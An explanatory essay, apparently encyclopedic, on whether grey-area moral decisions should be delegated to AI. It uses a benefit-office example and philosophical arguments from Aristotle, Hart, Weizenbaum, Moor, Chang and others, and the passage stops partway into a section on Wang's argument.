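# Delegating moral decisions to AI: grey-area cases, human judgement and public backlash

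## What the claim says, and the ideas it rests on

Delegation means letting another person, an organisation or a machine make a decision that one was entitled to make oneself. Public offices, banks and hospitals now delegate many decisions to software, such as who gets a loan, whose welfare payments stop and which patient receives a donor's kidney. Many of these decisions are routine. Others are grey-area cases, in which informed, reasonable people hesitate or disagree about what to do. The dispute over delegating moral decisions to AI is mostly about these cases.

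Critics of delegating moral decisions to AI tend to make three claims. The first is that automated systems cannot settle grey-area cases. The second is that people who rely on these systems lose their moral judgement and, with it, their moral authority, which is the standing to set the standards for a decision, overrule its outcome and answer for it. The third is that the public will revolt against the practice.

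Writers often don't separate the objection that AI makes poor moral decisions from the objection that people should make those decisions themselves. The Decision Lab's *Why Humans, Not Algorithms, Must Keep Authority Over Ethical Decisions*, an opinion piece from a behavioural-science consultancy, makes both. It argues that AI models absorb the prejudices in their training data and often cannot correct themselves. It also argues that following even a correct recommendation would leave people with a hollow kind of morality, because they find out what they care about by working through hard choices. This second argument would hold even if the concerns about prejudice were wrong.

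### A benefit with an income limit

Suppose a benefit pays £300 a month to anyone whose income in that calendar month is £1,000 or less. A woman who cleans offices earns £900 a month and qualifies. Her employer's payroll breaks down at the end of February, so her February wages reach her bank on 2 March. Her March wages arrive on time, on 31 March. The benefit office's records now show no income for February and £1,800 for March, so its software stops her March payment, even though she earned her usual £900 in each month.

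The software follows a binary decision procedure, which means it must return one of two answers for every case, here pay or stop. An official with the same file might have discretion, which is permission to depart from a rule or fill its gaps in view of the particular case. But a clerk ordered to apply only the limit also follows a binary procedure.

British welfare law has produced cases very close to this one. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, assesses income month by month. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers describes how the computer system counted some claimants' wages twice in one month and not at all in another when a weekend or bank holiday shifted their payday. Carer's Allowance has a similar cliff edge. According to the BBC's *Review of unpaid carer debts announced after damning report*, it pays £83.30 a week for at least 35 hours of care, and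 a carer who earns a penny over the weekly limit of £196 must repay the whole week's allowance.

### Four ways the case can be hard

Perhaps the software has only the amount and date of the 2 March payment, and no field to explain that it was February's pay. The philosopher Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), gives the example of a student who would qualify for a favourable loan despite having no credit history. A human adviser can learn that she is a student, but an automated system cannot take this into account if it does not collect that information. The problem here is missing facts, and the solution is to collect them.

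Knowing all the facts of a case does not help if a word in the rule is vague. Suppose the regulations tell the office to ignore "exceptional" payments. The cleaner's late wages were an ordinary payment that came at an unusual time, so it is unclear whether they count as exceptional. People can mishandle unclear rules without a computer, too. An independent review of Carer's Allowance found that official guidance on averaging fluctuating earnings had been unclear for a decade, and tens of thousands of carers ran up debts without realising they had broken the earnings limit, according to the British government's announcement, *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*.

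Even if the office has all the facts and every word is defined, so that income means money received in the calendar month, the rule gives a clear but perverse answer. It takes the benefit away from someone whose circumstances have not changed. This happened with Universal Credit. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal held that counting both payments in one month was so irrational as to be unlawful, according to the charity CPAG.

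A rule that gives the wrong result can sometimes be fixed by adding another rule. In the same case, a judge suggested moving the later payment into the next period when payday falls on a non-banking day and two roughly equal payments arrive. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* records her remark that the system had already absorbed numerous refinements "without fatally upsetting the computer". The government then changed the rules. According to CPAG's summary of the change, officials may split a double payment across two periods where that gives a more accurate result, so somebody still has to judge which result is more accurate.

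The fourth difficulty is a conflict of values. Suppose the office has discretion to pay the cleaner anyway. She had no wages at all in February and is behind with her rent, which is a good reason to pay. But other claimants whose wages came late never complained and got nothing, and an office that makes exceptions for those who write good letters is not treating people equally. Two officials could agree about every fact, every definition and the purpose of the rule, and still disagree about whether mercy or equal treatment should win. (Some philosophers think that certain choices of this kind involve incommensurable options, of which neither is better and which are not equally good either.)

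Only some of these problems are grey areas. Once people hear why the cleaner's March income doubled, hardly anyone will defend stopping her benefit under a rule meant for people with higher earnings. The Universal Credit fault was serious, but it is weak evidence that machines cannot settle grey-area cases, because the right answer was not much in doubt. A real test needs cases where values conflict or where reasonable people dispute what a vague term means.

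In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished decisions under clear standards from decisions under fuzzy ones. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, so we can judge a bettor by his record alone. We can't count a professor's "correct" grades in the same way, but we can read the professor's reasons for each grade and judge whether they are good. On Moor's account, we can also examine a machine's competence in grey-area cases, provided that it can give reasons.

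### Three kinds of system

Whether a machine can show the reasons for its decisions depends largely on the kind of machine. The oldest kind follows fixed rules that programmers have written, such as "if income this month exceeds £1,000, stop the payment". Anyone with access to the code can see why the cleaner lost her money. Moor's example was a more elaborate system of this kind, MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with over 200 rules. It recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could show how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

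A statistical score with a cut-off works differently. A program finds patterns in thousands of past cases and uses them to give each new case a number. Suppose it puts the chance that the cleaner is being overpaid at 72%, because in past cases a sudden jump in income often went with undeclared work, and the office stops payment above 70%. Nobody wrote a rule about late wages, and perhaps nobody can explain the 72% either, since some of these models are too complicated even for specialists to interpret. The cut-off turns a graded score into a yes or no, so claimants at 69% and 71%, whose cases may be almost identical, get opposite answers.

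The third sort is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, which can read the regulations, the cleaner's letter and a note from her employer, and write a decision with reasons. It can choose pay or stop, but it can also ask for a payslip, propose that the office average the two months, or mark the case as doubtful and pass it to an official. Developers increasingly build such models into agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that agents plan and adapt to context, and do more than execute rules specified in advance.

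"Binary" therefore describes the first two kinds of system fairly well, as benefit offices and lenders tend to use them. It describes a language model only when the office demands a one-word answer, in which case the office has made the procedure binary. Some familiar objections miss this. In Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, a consultant says of ethical dilemmas that "AI can't do it". The explanation given is that such tools seek the most efficient path, not the most ethical one. That is a reasonable worry about a program built to maximise one number. But a language model can set out the case for mercy and the case for equal treatment, so a critic needs a different argument, such as that its judgement is poor or that the reasons it writes have little to do with how it reached its answer.

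### How the claims come apart

Suppose the office's software handles late wages badly and always will. An official reads every refusal, calls the employer and overrules the software when it is wrong. She keeps her skill and authority, and the public isn't angry because the mistakes never reach a claimant. In this office, the claim about the software's ability is true, but the claims about human judgement and public backlash are false.

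In another office, the software decides late-wage cases as well as the best official ever did, and claimants are happy with it. After ten years, nobody on the staff can judge such a case, and nobody has the power to reverse a decision. Only the claim about authority is true there. Software could also decide well, under officials who keep full control of it, and still lead to street protests because people hate the idea of a machine ruling on their rent.

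The claim about authority also covers both losing skill at judgement and losing the power to overrule, and either can happen without the other. A judge, for example, can become worse at deciding cases but stay in office.

Engin and colleagues defend a version of the authority claim in which government has a "non-delegable core". They base this on the accountability that any decision exercising governing authority requires, whatever the quality of the algorithm's output. Better software therefore cannot refute their argument, but the argument also does not imply that a human official would treat the cleaner better.

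Nor would proof of the ability claim settle whether to delegate, since the alternative to a flawed machine is a flawed person. Moor noted that even the limits logic places on computers seem to apply to people as well, so that what matters is how the two compare. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, concedes a good deal to the critics. Logic, probability and strategy all have precise mathematical frameworks, he writes, and moral reasoning has none that is broadly accepted. He still finds seven reasons to automate some moral decisions:

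- Some decisions must come faster than people can make them.
- Some come in numbers that no staff could handle.
- In some, such as matching kidney donors to patients, the moral weighing is tangled up with a very large computation.
- A machine may predict consequences better than people do.
- A policy fixed in advance is more transparent than case-by-case judgement.
- People decide badly when they are tired, drunk or personally involved.
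- Automation is cheaper.

The point about transparency may be the strongest for a benefit office. An auditor can test software on a thousand invented claimants, and nobody can bribe it. But Conitzer notes that much of that advantage is lost if officials can overrule the system freely, while bad decisions stand if they can't. He suggests a possible compromise in which only a supermajority of human judges could overturn a result. He does not argue that the benefits outweigh the risks in any particular use.

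### Leibniz, Weizenbaum and a lost IBM page

The hope that calculation could end moral disputes is much older than the computer. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a notation, which he called a universal characteristic, with a sign for every simple idea. Combinations of signs would represent complex ideas, and people would reason by rearranging the signs according to fixed rules, as in algebra. Louis Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012) quotes a 1677 letter to Jean Galloys in which Leibniz wrote that with such a notation people could reason in metaphysics and ethics more or less as they do in geometry. Two philosophers who disagreed would take up their pens, call in a friend if they wished, and say, "Let us calculate!"

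In the cleaner's case, the calculation would force somebody to define "income", which is a real gain. It would also confirm that 1,800 is more than 1,000, but nobody disputed that. On Couturat's account, a deduction shows what necessarily follows from its premises, so the relative weight of mercy and equal treatment would have to be among the premises from the start. Leibniz did not think truth was a matter of choice, because he believed that a correct arrangement of signs matches a real order in things. But people who disagree about the weights would also disagree about that order. The Decision Lab expects that people using a moral calculus would still argue over how to represent a situation in logical terms. This is a fair prediction, since Conitzer concedes that there is no agreed framework.

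Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was troubled that its users thought it was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might get some of them right. But he wrote that they should not be given such tasks, because they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *The Limits of Computation*, 2023). His argument rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is calculation, which a program can do, while choosing comes from judgement and can take account of emotions.

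Weizenbaum's conclusion is milder than that passage. In the longer extract that Berry (2024) gives in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum writes that since there is at present no way to make computers wise, people ought not at present to give them tasks that demand wisdom. "At present" leaves open whether computers could be given such tasks later, while "always and necessarily" settles the question permanently, so a defender of Weizenbaum has to choose between the two.

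Moor's paper was partly a reply to Weizenbaum. He pointed out that "bases" might mean a computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and that Weizenbaum had not shown either to be necessarily unacceptable. A doctor from abroad is an outsider but may still be the most competent person in the village to treat an infection. Moor thought the competence of computers should be judged on evidence, and in 1979 there was not yet enough to judge it. His one firm limit was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or the priorities among them. He thought this ruled out very little, since people seldom change their basic values. Read strictly, though, it may rule out a lot, because grey-area cases involve many small choices about which value takes priority, such as the choice between mercy and equal treatment in the cleaner's case.

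The best-known sentence in this debate, "a computer can never be held accountable", is also the most poorly sourced. It appears on a page said to come from IBM training material of 1979, which concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025) traced the page's history in *A computer can never be held accountable*. Someone found the page among their father's work papers, an image apparently first went online in February 2017, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without success, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The only evidence for the date is the word of the person who posted the image. Bonderud's article on IBM's own website repeats the line and the date without adding evidence for either. The sentence may well be genuine, but it isn't reliable evidence of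 IBM policy.

Weizenbaum had made a similar point to the IBM one in 1972, in a passage that Berry (2023) also quotes. He argued that when no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it. Goetze adds that greater accuracy does not remove the problem, because even accurate systems make some errors and someone has to answer for them. But the IBM conclusion follows only if nobody else can answer for a computer's decision, and Goetze thinks the people who build and deploy the system can. He proposes that they take responsibility for what it does by explaining, apologising and putting things right, much as parents do for a child whose behaviour they did not control.

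Moor observed that one cannot sue a computer, and he worried about people who would use one to avoid responsibility for their decisions. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority.

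## Argument: why fixed rules misjudge some cases

Aristotle made a classic argument against deciding by fixed rules in *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. He was discussing equity, the correction of a general law in a case where applying it as written would be unjust. Laws are general, he argued, but on some subjects no general statement is correct every time. Lawmakers who need a law anyway choose one that is right in most cases, "being quite aware that it does not hold good for all" (in the translation *Of equity*). Better drafting would not solve this, because the problem lies in the variety of human affairs.

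Aristotle wanted a judge faced with an exception to decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. He compared such a decision to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

Aristotle's test works well for the cleaner whose February wages arrived on 2 March. Whoever set the £1,000 limit would hardly have wanted to count two months' pay as one. Aristotle adds that the lawmaker would have put the correction into the law if he had known of the case, so an exception can become a rule once somebody has noticed it. The British government made such a rule for Universal Credit after the 2020 judgment. Lawmakers can't write all the exceptions in advance, as Aristotle argues, but they can still write many of them.

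The test is much less useful when the lawmakers would have disagreed. Some members of a parliament would put mercy first and others would put equal treatment first, so there may be no fact about what "the lawmaker" would have said. The argument also applies to people as much as to computers, since a clerk bound by the limit makes the same mistakes.

### Vehicles in the park

Aristotle's judge knows what the law means and can see that the result is wrong, but often the meaning itself is in doubt. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to communicate.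 Around this settled core is what he called the penumbra, where the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to apply.

Deduction alone cannot settle borderline cases. If no vehicle may enter the park and a toy car is a vehicle, then the toy car may not enter. But logic does not establish that a toy car is a vehicle, so, as Hart wrote, "someone must take the responsibility" of deciding.

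Hart used this to explain what is wrong with formalism, which is deciding by the letter of a rule whatever the result in the particular case. He thought formalist judges went wrong by hiding a choice, or by missing that they had one, and not by using too much logic, as their critics claimed. A formalist might take three features of an ordinary car, that it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and treat them as the definition of a vehicle. The park must then turn away a child's electric car but let bicycles in. A programmer who has to define "vehicle" in code can easily do the same thing, and that decision is made in advance for every visitor.

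Sticking to the everyday meaning of a word can still be sensible. Hart mentioned a defendant who had taken a stolen aeroplane across state lines, under a law against doing this with stolen vehicles. He allowed that in criminal law a judge may think it fairer to use the meaning that would occur to an ordinary person, even if this sacrifices other values.

He also warned against assuming that a decision is moral because it isn't mechanical. A judge under the Nazis could choose a sentence carefully to terrorise the public and keep the prisoner's family in suspense, and that decision would be intelligent and serve a purpose. A language model that reads rules in light of their purpose also avoids formalism, but whether it decides well still depends on what the purpose is.

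In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) replied with a harder example, in which some citizens want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, a system that applies only the words of a rule can go wrong even in core cases. The cleaner's £1,800 is one such case, because it was undeniably income received in March.

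Some judges and legal scholars have suggested using language models to find out what legal words ordinarily mean. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that this does not remove the judge's discretion, because applying a legal term always involves a judgement about what ought to happen. A model's output may indicate that people seldom call roller skates vehicles, but that does not settle whether a park that bans vehicles should keep skaters out. This is a good objection to relying only on a model's definition. It has less force if the judge also asks what the ban is for. Only tests can show how well models weigh a law's wording against fairness.

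### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Some philosophers go further than Aristotle or Hart and hold that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a definition of the view they reject, the codifiability thesis. According to that thesis, universal rules could capture the true moral theory, and a person with no moral education could apply them competently in any situation. The uncodifiability thesis denies this, which can be a modest claim because the codifiability thesis is so strong. If the whole of morality were "don't be cruel", but recognising cruelty took some experience of people, morality would be uncodifiable in this sense.

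Philosophers who accept the uncodifiability thesis disagree about why it is true. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy take the boldest view. Enjoyment usually counts in favour of doing something, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse, so a particularist doubts that any general principle about enjoyment is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* also describes a more cautious version, which accepts that some principles may be true but holds that good moral thinking does not depend on them. Other philosophers believe in principles but think that applying them takes judgement. Even John Stuart Mill, who believed in one supreme principle, wrote that people cannot frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions.

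The philosopher John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), quotes John McDowell's well-known 1979 statement that, however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". A defender of such codes can reply that each failure can be fixed by adding another clause, even if the finished code would be very long.

A better reason to doubt fixed rules is that they need interpretation, and any rule about how to interpret them would need interpretation too. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that there may be no final set of rules that guarantees a machine will interpret our other rules as we wish. It concludes that nobody can exhaustively program a perfectly moral agent in advance, and that researchers should try to build machines that show good character in how they interpret rules. This seems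 right, but human officials aren't guaranteed to interpret rules as we wish either.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) turned the uncodifiability thesis against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control. Danaher sets out their argument in three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
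2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

They did not commit to a view of what moral judgement requires. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to bring one's principles and intuitions into balance, but they thought that a programmed robot could have none of these. They wrote that, if they were right, their claims "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity".

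### Machines that learn from cases

Most of their effort went into the second step, as Danaher noticed, but the problem is in the first. With machine learning, the programmer does not have to state any moral principles, because the program finds its own patterns in sample cases. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* accuses Purves and his colleagues of relying on "an outdated picture of AI research". A program that learns chess becomes sensitive to things like the safety of the king without being given a rule about them. The article describes a similar proposal by Noah Goodall for self-driving cars. Engineers would show a network recordings of crashes and near misses, people would score the possible actions as morally better or worse, and the network would adjust to the scores.

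Purves and his colleagues could reply that a trained network still follows instructions, since running it is only arithmetic on a long list of numbers. That is true, but it changes the meaning of "codifiable". The uncodifiability thesis denies that there are rules which a morally uneducated person could read and apply, and nobody could learn how to treat a late payslip by reading the billions of numbers in a language model. So McDowell may be right that good judgement cannot be reduced to such rules, and a machine might still have it, as some people do without being able to state their principles.

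The argument that morality cannot be fully codified therefore does not prove that learned models can never judge well, though it still counts against trying to write a complete moral rulebook for a machine. Nor does the argument's failure show that any existing model judges well.

*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) even uses Aristotle to support the other side. He held that the young cannot have practical wisdom, because it comes from experience, and the paper likens this to a machine that improves by training on realistic data. It also suggests letting machines learn by observing people of exemplary character. As the paper partly admits, the comparison works only if performing a task well is the same as acting virtuously. Aristotle denied this. He held that a person who does the right thing acts virtuously only if he chooses it for its own sake.

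### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection is close to Aristotle's point and does not depend on whether morality can be written down as rules. They argue that just war theory, the main tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, requires combatants to act for the moral reasons that justify an attack. A weapon would not do this, they say, even if it picked legitimate targets every time. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but does not care about the reasons behind them. Most of us would be uneasy about a government that deliberately recruited an army of such people.

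Critics answer that results matter more. Danaher imagines a human soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and error-prone in the field and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no grasp of moral reasons that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to justify the extra victims by the soldier's good intentions. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) adds that real soldiers do not reliably act for the right reasons. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Purves and his colleagues accept that other benefits could outweigh their objection. They concede that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be morally better than an ordinary one.

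This second objection does still apply to machine learning. The Gradient's article argues that training makes a network sensitive to reasons, but a smoke alarm is sensitive to smoke without caring about fires. Training can likewise improve a machine's decisions without giving it any concern for the people they affect.

However, the objection is no longer about misjudging cases, because it applies equally to a machine that never misjudges one. It also matters more for some decisions than for others. The cleaner wants the right payment on the right day and may not mind whether the official who approved it felt sympathy, but we may well owe more than accuracy to a person we are about to kill. Two of the three philosophers have since taken the argument in this direction. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics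 have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be worse than being killed by a person. They now base their case on respect for the target, whose life has a value that a machine cannot understand.

### The German rule on choosing between lives

In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked a committee to draw up ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The eighth of its twenty rules covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. According to the official English version, these decisions cannot be "clearly standardized", or programmed so that they are "ethically unquestionable".

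The German original, from the Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren (2017), is a little clearer. It calls such decisions "nicht eindeutig normierbar", which means that nobody can lay down an unambiguous norm for them. The English word "standardized" wrongly suggests technical standards. The decisions are also not "ethisch zweifelsfrei programmierbar", or programmable in a way that leaves no ethical doubt. So the commission claimed only that any program for these situations would be open to moral dispute, not that engineers could not write one. The English version also overstates the human driver's ability by referring to "the moral capacity to make correct judgements", where the German describes the driver only as responsible and capable of moral judgement.

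The commission's first reason was that dilemmas depend on the details of the situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it. Its second was that German law judges them afterwards. A driver who kills one person to save several others has acted unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame, and a court can take the special circumstances into account. The commission thought that lawyers could not readily turn such verdicts into general instructions issued beforehand, which is Aristotle's argument about lawmakers applied to programmers.

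Yet the commission went on to give several general instructions. A car must sacrifice property or animals if that will prevent injury to people. It must not choose between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Under Rule 9, victims may not be offset against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two provisions are hard to reconcile, since a car programmed to reduce injuries will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid three.

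An automated car also has to follow some policy about who gets hit, even if that policy is always to brake in a straight line. The commission accepted that automated driving might be ethically required if it prevented enough harm, so it did not regard a disputable program as a reason to keep people at the wheel.

Some advocates of moral machines would ask a person when there is time. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who work on machines that behave ethically, recommend keeping humans involved where people disagree about the ethics. That would rule out full automation in most grey-area cases.

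### What fixed rules are good for

Aristotle and Hart show that fixed rules give wrong results in some cases, but not that officials with discretion make fewer mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people claim the cleaner's benefit and the income limit gives a perverse result for 200 of them. The office then lets officials depart from the rule, and they correct 180 of those cases. But they also wrongly depart from it for 3% of the 9,800 ordinary claimants, which is 294 people, so the office now gets 314 cases wrong instead of 200. With these numbers, discretion reduces errors only if officials wrongly depart from the rule in fewer than about 1.8% of ordinary cases.

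The rule's mistakes are also easier to find and correct than the officials' 294. A claimant can read the income limit and plan around it, and if it produces absurd results, campaigners can point to the clause and Parliament can change it. The officials' mistakes may depend on who opened the file, how tired she was, and whether she liked the claimant's surname, so two people in identical circumstances can get different answers without ever knowing it.

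These are old arguments for the rule of law, and they apply to software too. Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, list consistency and objectivity among the reasons organisations automate decisions. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes much further. He writes that we have to take people as we find them, biases included, but that we could make robots into "unbiased engines of legal purpose", and that using them would perfect the rule of law. This is too optimistic about systems that learn from past decisions, because they can also learn the prejudice in those decisions. An unfair rule also stays unfair when a machine applies it to everyone. But MacIntosh is right that the discretion that lets people be merciful also lets them be spiteful.

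Woodruff and colleagues held workshops with 60 people in four countries. Participants felt that automated decisions also lacked what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. However, negotiation tends to favour people who are good at it.

This creates a problem for people who defend machines by saying they can learn. The argument from uncodifiability does not apply to a language model, because nobody has to write down how it decides. For the same reason, the cleaner cannot look up its rule before she claims, and it may answer differently if she rewords her letter. It therefore has some of a human official's flexibility but lacks some of the predictability that made software attractive.

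Lawmakers can try to keep the benefits of a strict rule while allowing exceptions by attaching a hardship clause. Hart would probably have approved, if the rule still decided the ordinary cases. He reminded American lawyers that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines", and complained that they were so preoccupied with the penumbra of borderline cases that they forgot the core of clear ones.

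### If hard cases have right answers

Hart believed that judges have to make new law when the existing rules don't settle a case. On a rival view, the purposes that guide a judge are already latent in the law, and the judge only draws them out. Hart rejected this view as needlessly mysterious. Ronald Dworkin later became its best-known defender.

In Dworkin's favourite example, a New York case of 1889, a young man had murdered his grandfather to get his inheritance. The will was valid and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law, although no legislature had enacted it as a rule. He thought that one side in a hard case normally has a right to win, and that the judge must discover which by finding the principles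 that best fit and justify the law as a whole. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with superhuman learning and patience, who could do this properly.

If Dworkin is right, a procedure that must answer pay or refuse is not wrong in itself, because one of the two answers is correct. A machine could be better than any human judge at part of Hercules's job, since it can read every statute and past decision. It would still have to determine which principles best justify them, which is a question of political morality. Two capable models might give different answers, and nobody has a list of right answers to check them against. Dworkin accepted that a right answer may exist even when nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. We would have to judge the models by the reasons they give, as Moor suggested for the professor's grades.

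If Hart is right, the rule does not settle borderline cases, so even a more capable AI cannot find an existing answer to them. It may choose sensibly, but it will be making law, which makes Pruss and Allen's complaint about democratic legitimacy much more serious. Whoever decides that the cleaner's late wages count as "exceptional" is then making a small addition to the benefit rules, and the office has to explain why it left that decision to software.

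## Argument: choices in which neither option is better

Hart and Dworkin disagreed about whether the law contains an answer to every hard case. Some philosophers think that certain choices, legal or not, have no best answer, even for someone who knows everything relevant.

The usual example of such a choice comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother, who had already lost a son to the war. Wang (2026) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the student could have known exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how miserable his mother would be, and still have found neither option better.

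Two options can be unequal even when neither is better, and improving one of them can show this. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. The cook then adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the two desserts had been equally tasty, the improved pie would now taste better than the sorbet. But the taster may still have no preference, in which case the original desserts were not equally tasty.

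Philosophers call this the small improvement test. For any two options A and B, and a slightly better version of A called A+, it runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.

Options that meet these conditions are incommensurable. Chang uses the word more broadly, for any things that no common unit can measure, even if one is clearly better. An official torn between mercy for the cleaner and equal treatment for other claimants can use the test too. Suppose she learns that the cleaner owes another £20 in rent, which slightly strengthens the case for mercy. If the two sides had been exactly balanced, the extra £20 would make mercy the better choice.

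A choice between very different goods can still be easy. Wang's example is the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) compares careers in music and accounting. An extra $500 a year for the accountant might not settle the choice, but a highly paid job in music might. So incommensurability holds between particular options, not between music and money in general.

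### A fourth way to compare

Chang argues that we can still compare such options, and that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. If one dessert is better than another, the difference in value favours one of them, and if they are equally good, there is no such difference. The sorbet and the pie please in very different ways, but the difference favours neither. To be on a par, they must also be in roughly the same range of value, since a thimbleful of sorbet would be worse than a generous slice of pie.

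Chang uses Mozart and Michelangelo to argue that these options are comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, she imagines a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with that last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step along the series could not make comparison impossible, and concludes that we can also compare Mozart with Michelangelo. This reasoning is open to doubt because it resembles the argument that nobody ever goes bald, since losing one hair never makes the difference.

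On Chang's view, a person whose options are on a par can commit to one of them, and the commitment creates a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between philosophy and law might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and philosophy may then become the better career for her. Or she can drift into law, as Chang says many law students do, because it will please her parents.

### Goodman's hard limit

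*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) applies Chang's theory to AI. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good or bad about an outcome to one number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal, so no objective function can represent them. Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve some choices and should not be asked to.

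He uses the same reasoning against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by watching what they choose. If Chang is right, a person may have no preference until she commits to one, so her earlier choices would not reveal it.

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and is meant to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness. One requires that men and women have the same chance of a recommendation, while another requires this only for those who would be good at the job. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three attractive conditions of this kind generally cannot all be met at once. Goodman infers that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

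This inference is too quick, because one definition could still be better than the others for this employer and this job even if the employer can't satisfy them all. Goodman would need to show that a small improvement in one definition doesn't settle the choice, and he doesn't. His conclusion also leaves a large role for machines, since he accepts that a system can apply a definition of fairness once people have committed to it.

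### Bringing people in at the hard choices

Chang is more hopeful about machines than Goodman. In *Human in the Loop!*, she accepts that machines will increasingly make choices for people, and suggests designing them to recognise hard choices and ask for human input when they meet one. She argues that engineers now tend to weight each criterion and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable, according to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They therefore never find out which choices were hard.

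Her research team is trying to build such a system. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment example in which the software flags two candidates who are on a par and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. The committee's answer also changes how the software treats later candidates. The project lasts one year and uses simplified "toy" models, so we cannot yet learn much from it about real hiring.

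This differs from sending a case to a person when the system has low confidence in its answer. Even if the software has high confidence that one candidate is more productive and the other more creative, the choice between them may still be hard.

*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) points out that Chang developed her theory for a single person or authority. It argues that when a decision affects many people with different interests and unequal power, settling it is a political matter that requires deliberation among them. This correction is important for public decisions. Sartre's student would mainly shape his own life by committing to one option, though his mother would have to live with it too. When a benefit office commits to equal treatment over mercy, the cleaner bears the consequences.

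### Who gets the liver

Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, presented the most detailed version of the argument at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Wang thinks Goodman and Chang were too vague about which machines they meant. His own argument is about any system that makes decisions by optimising, which means looking for the best option given its objectives.

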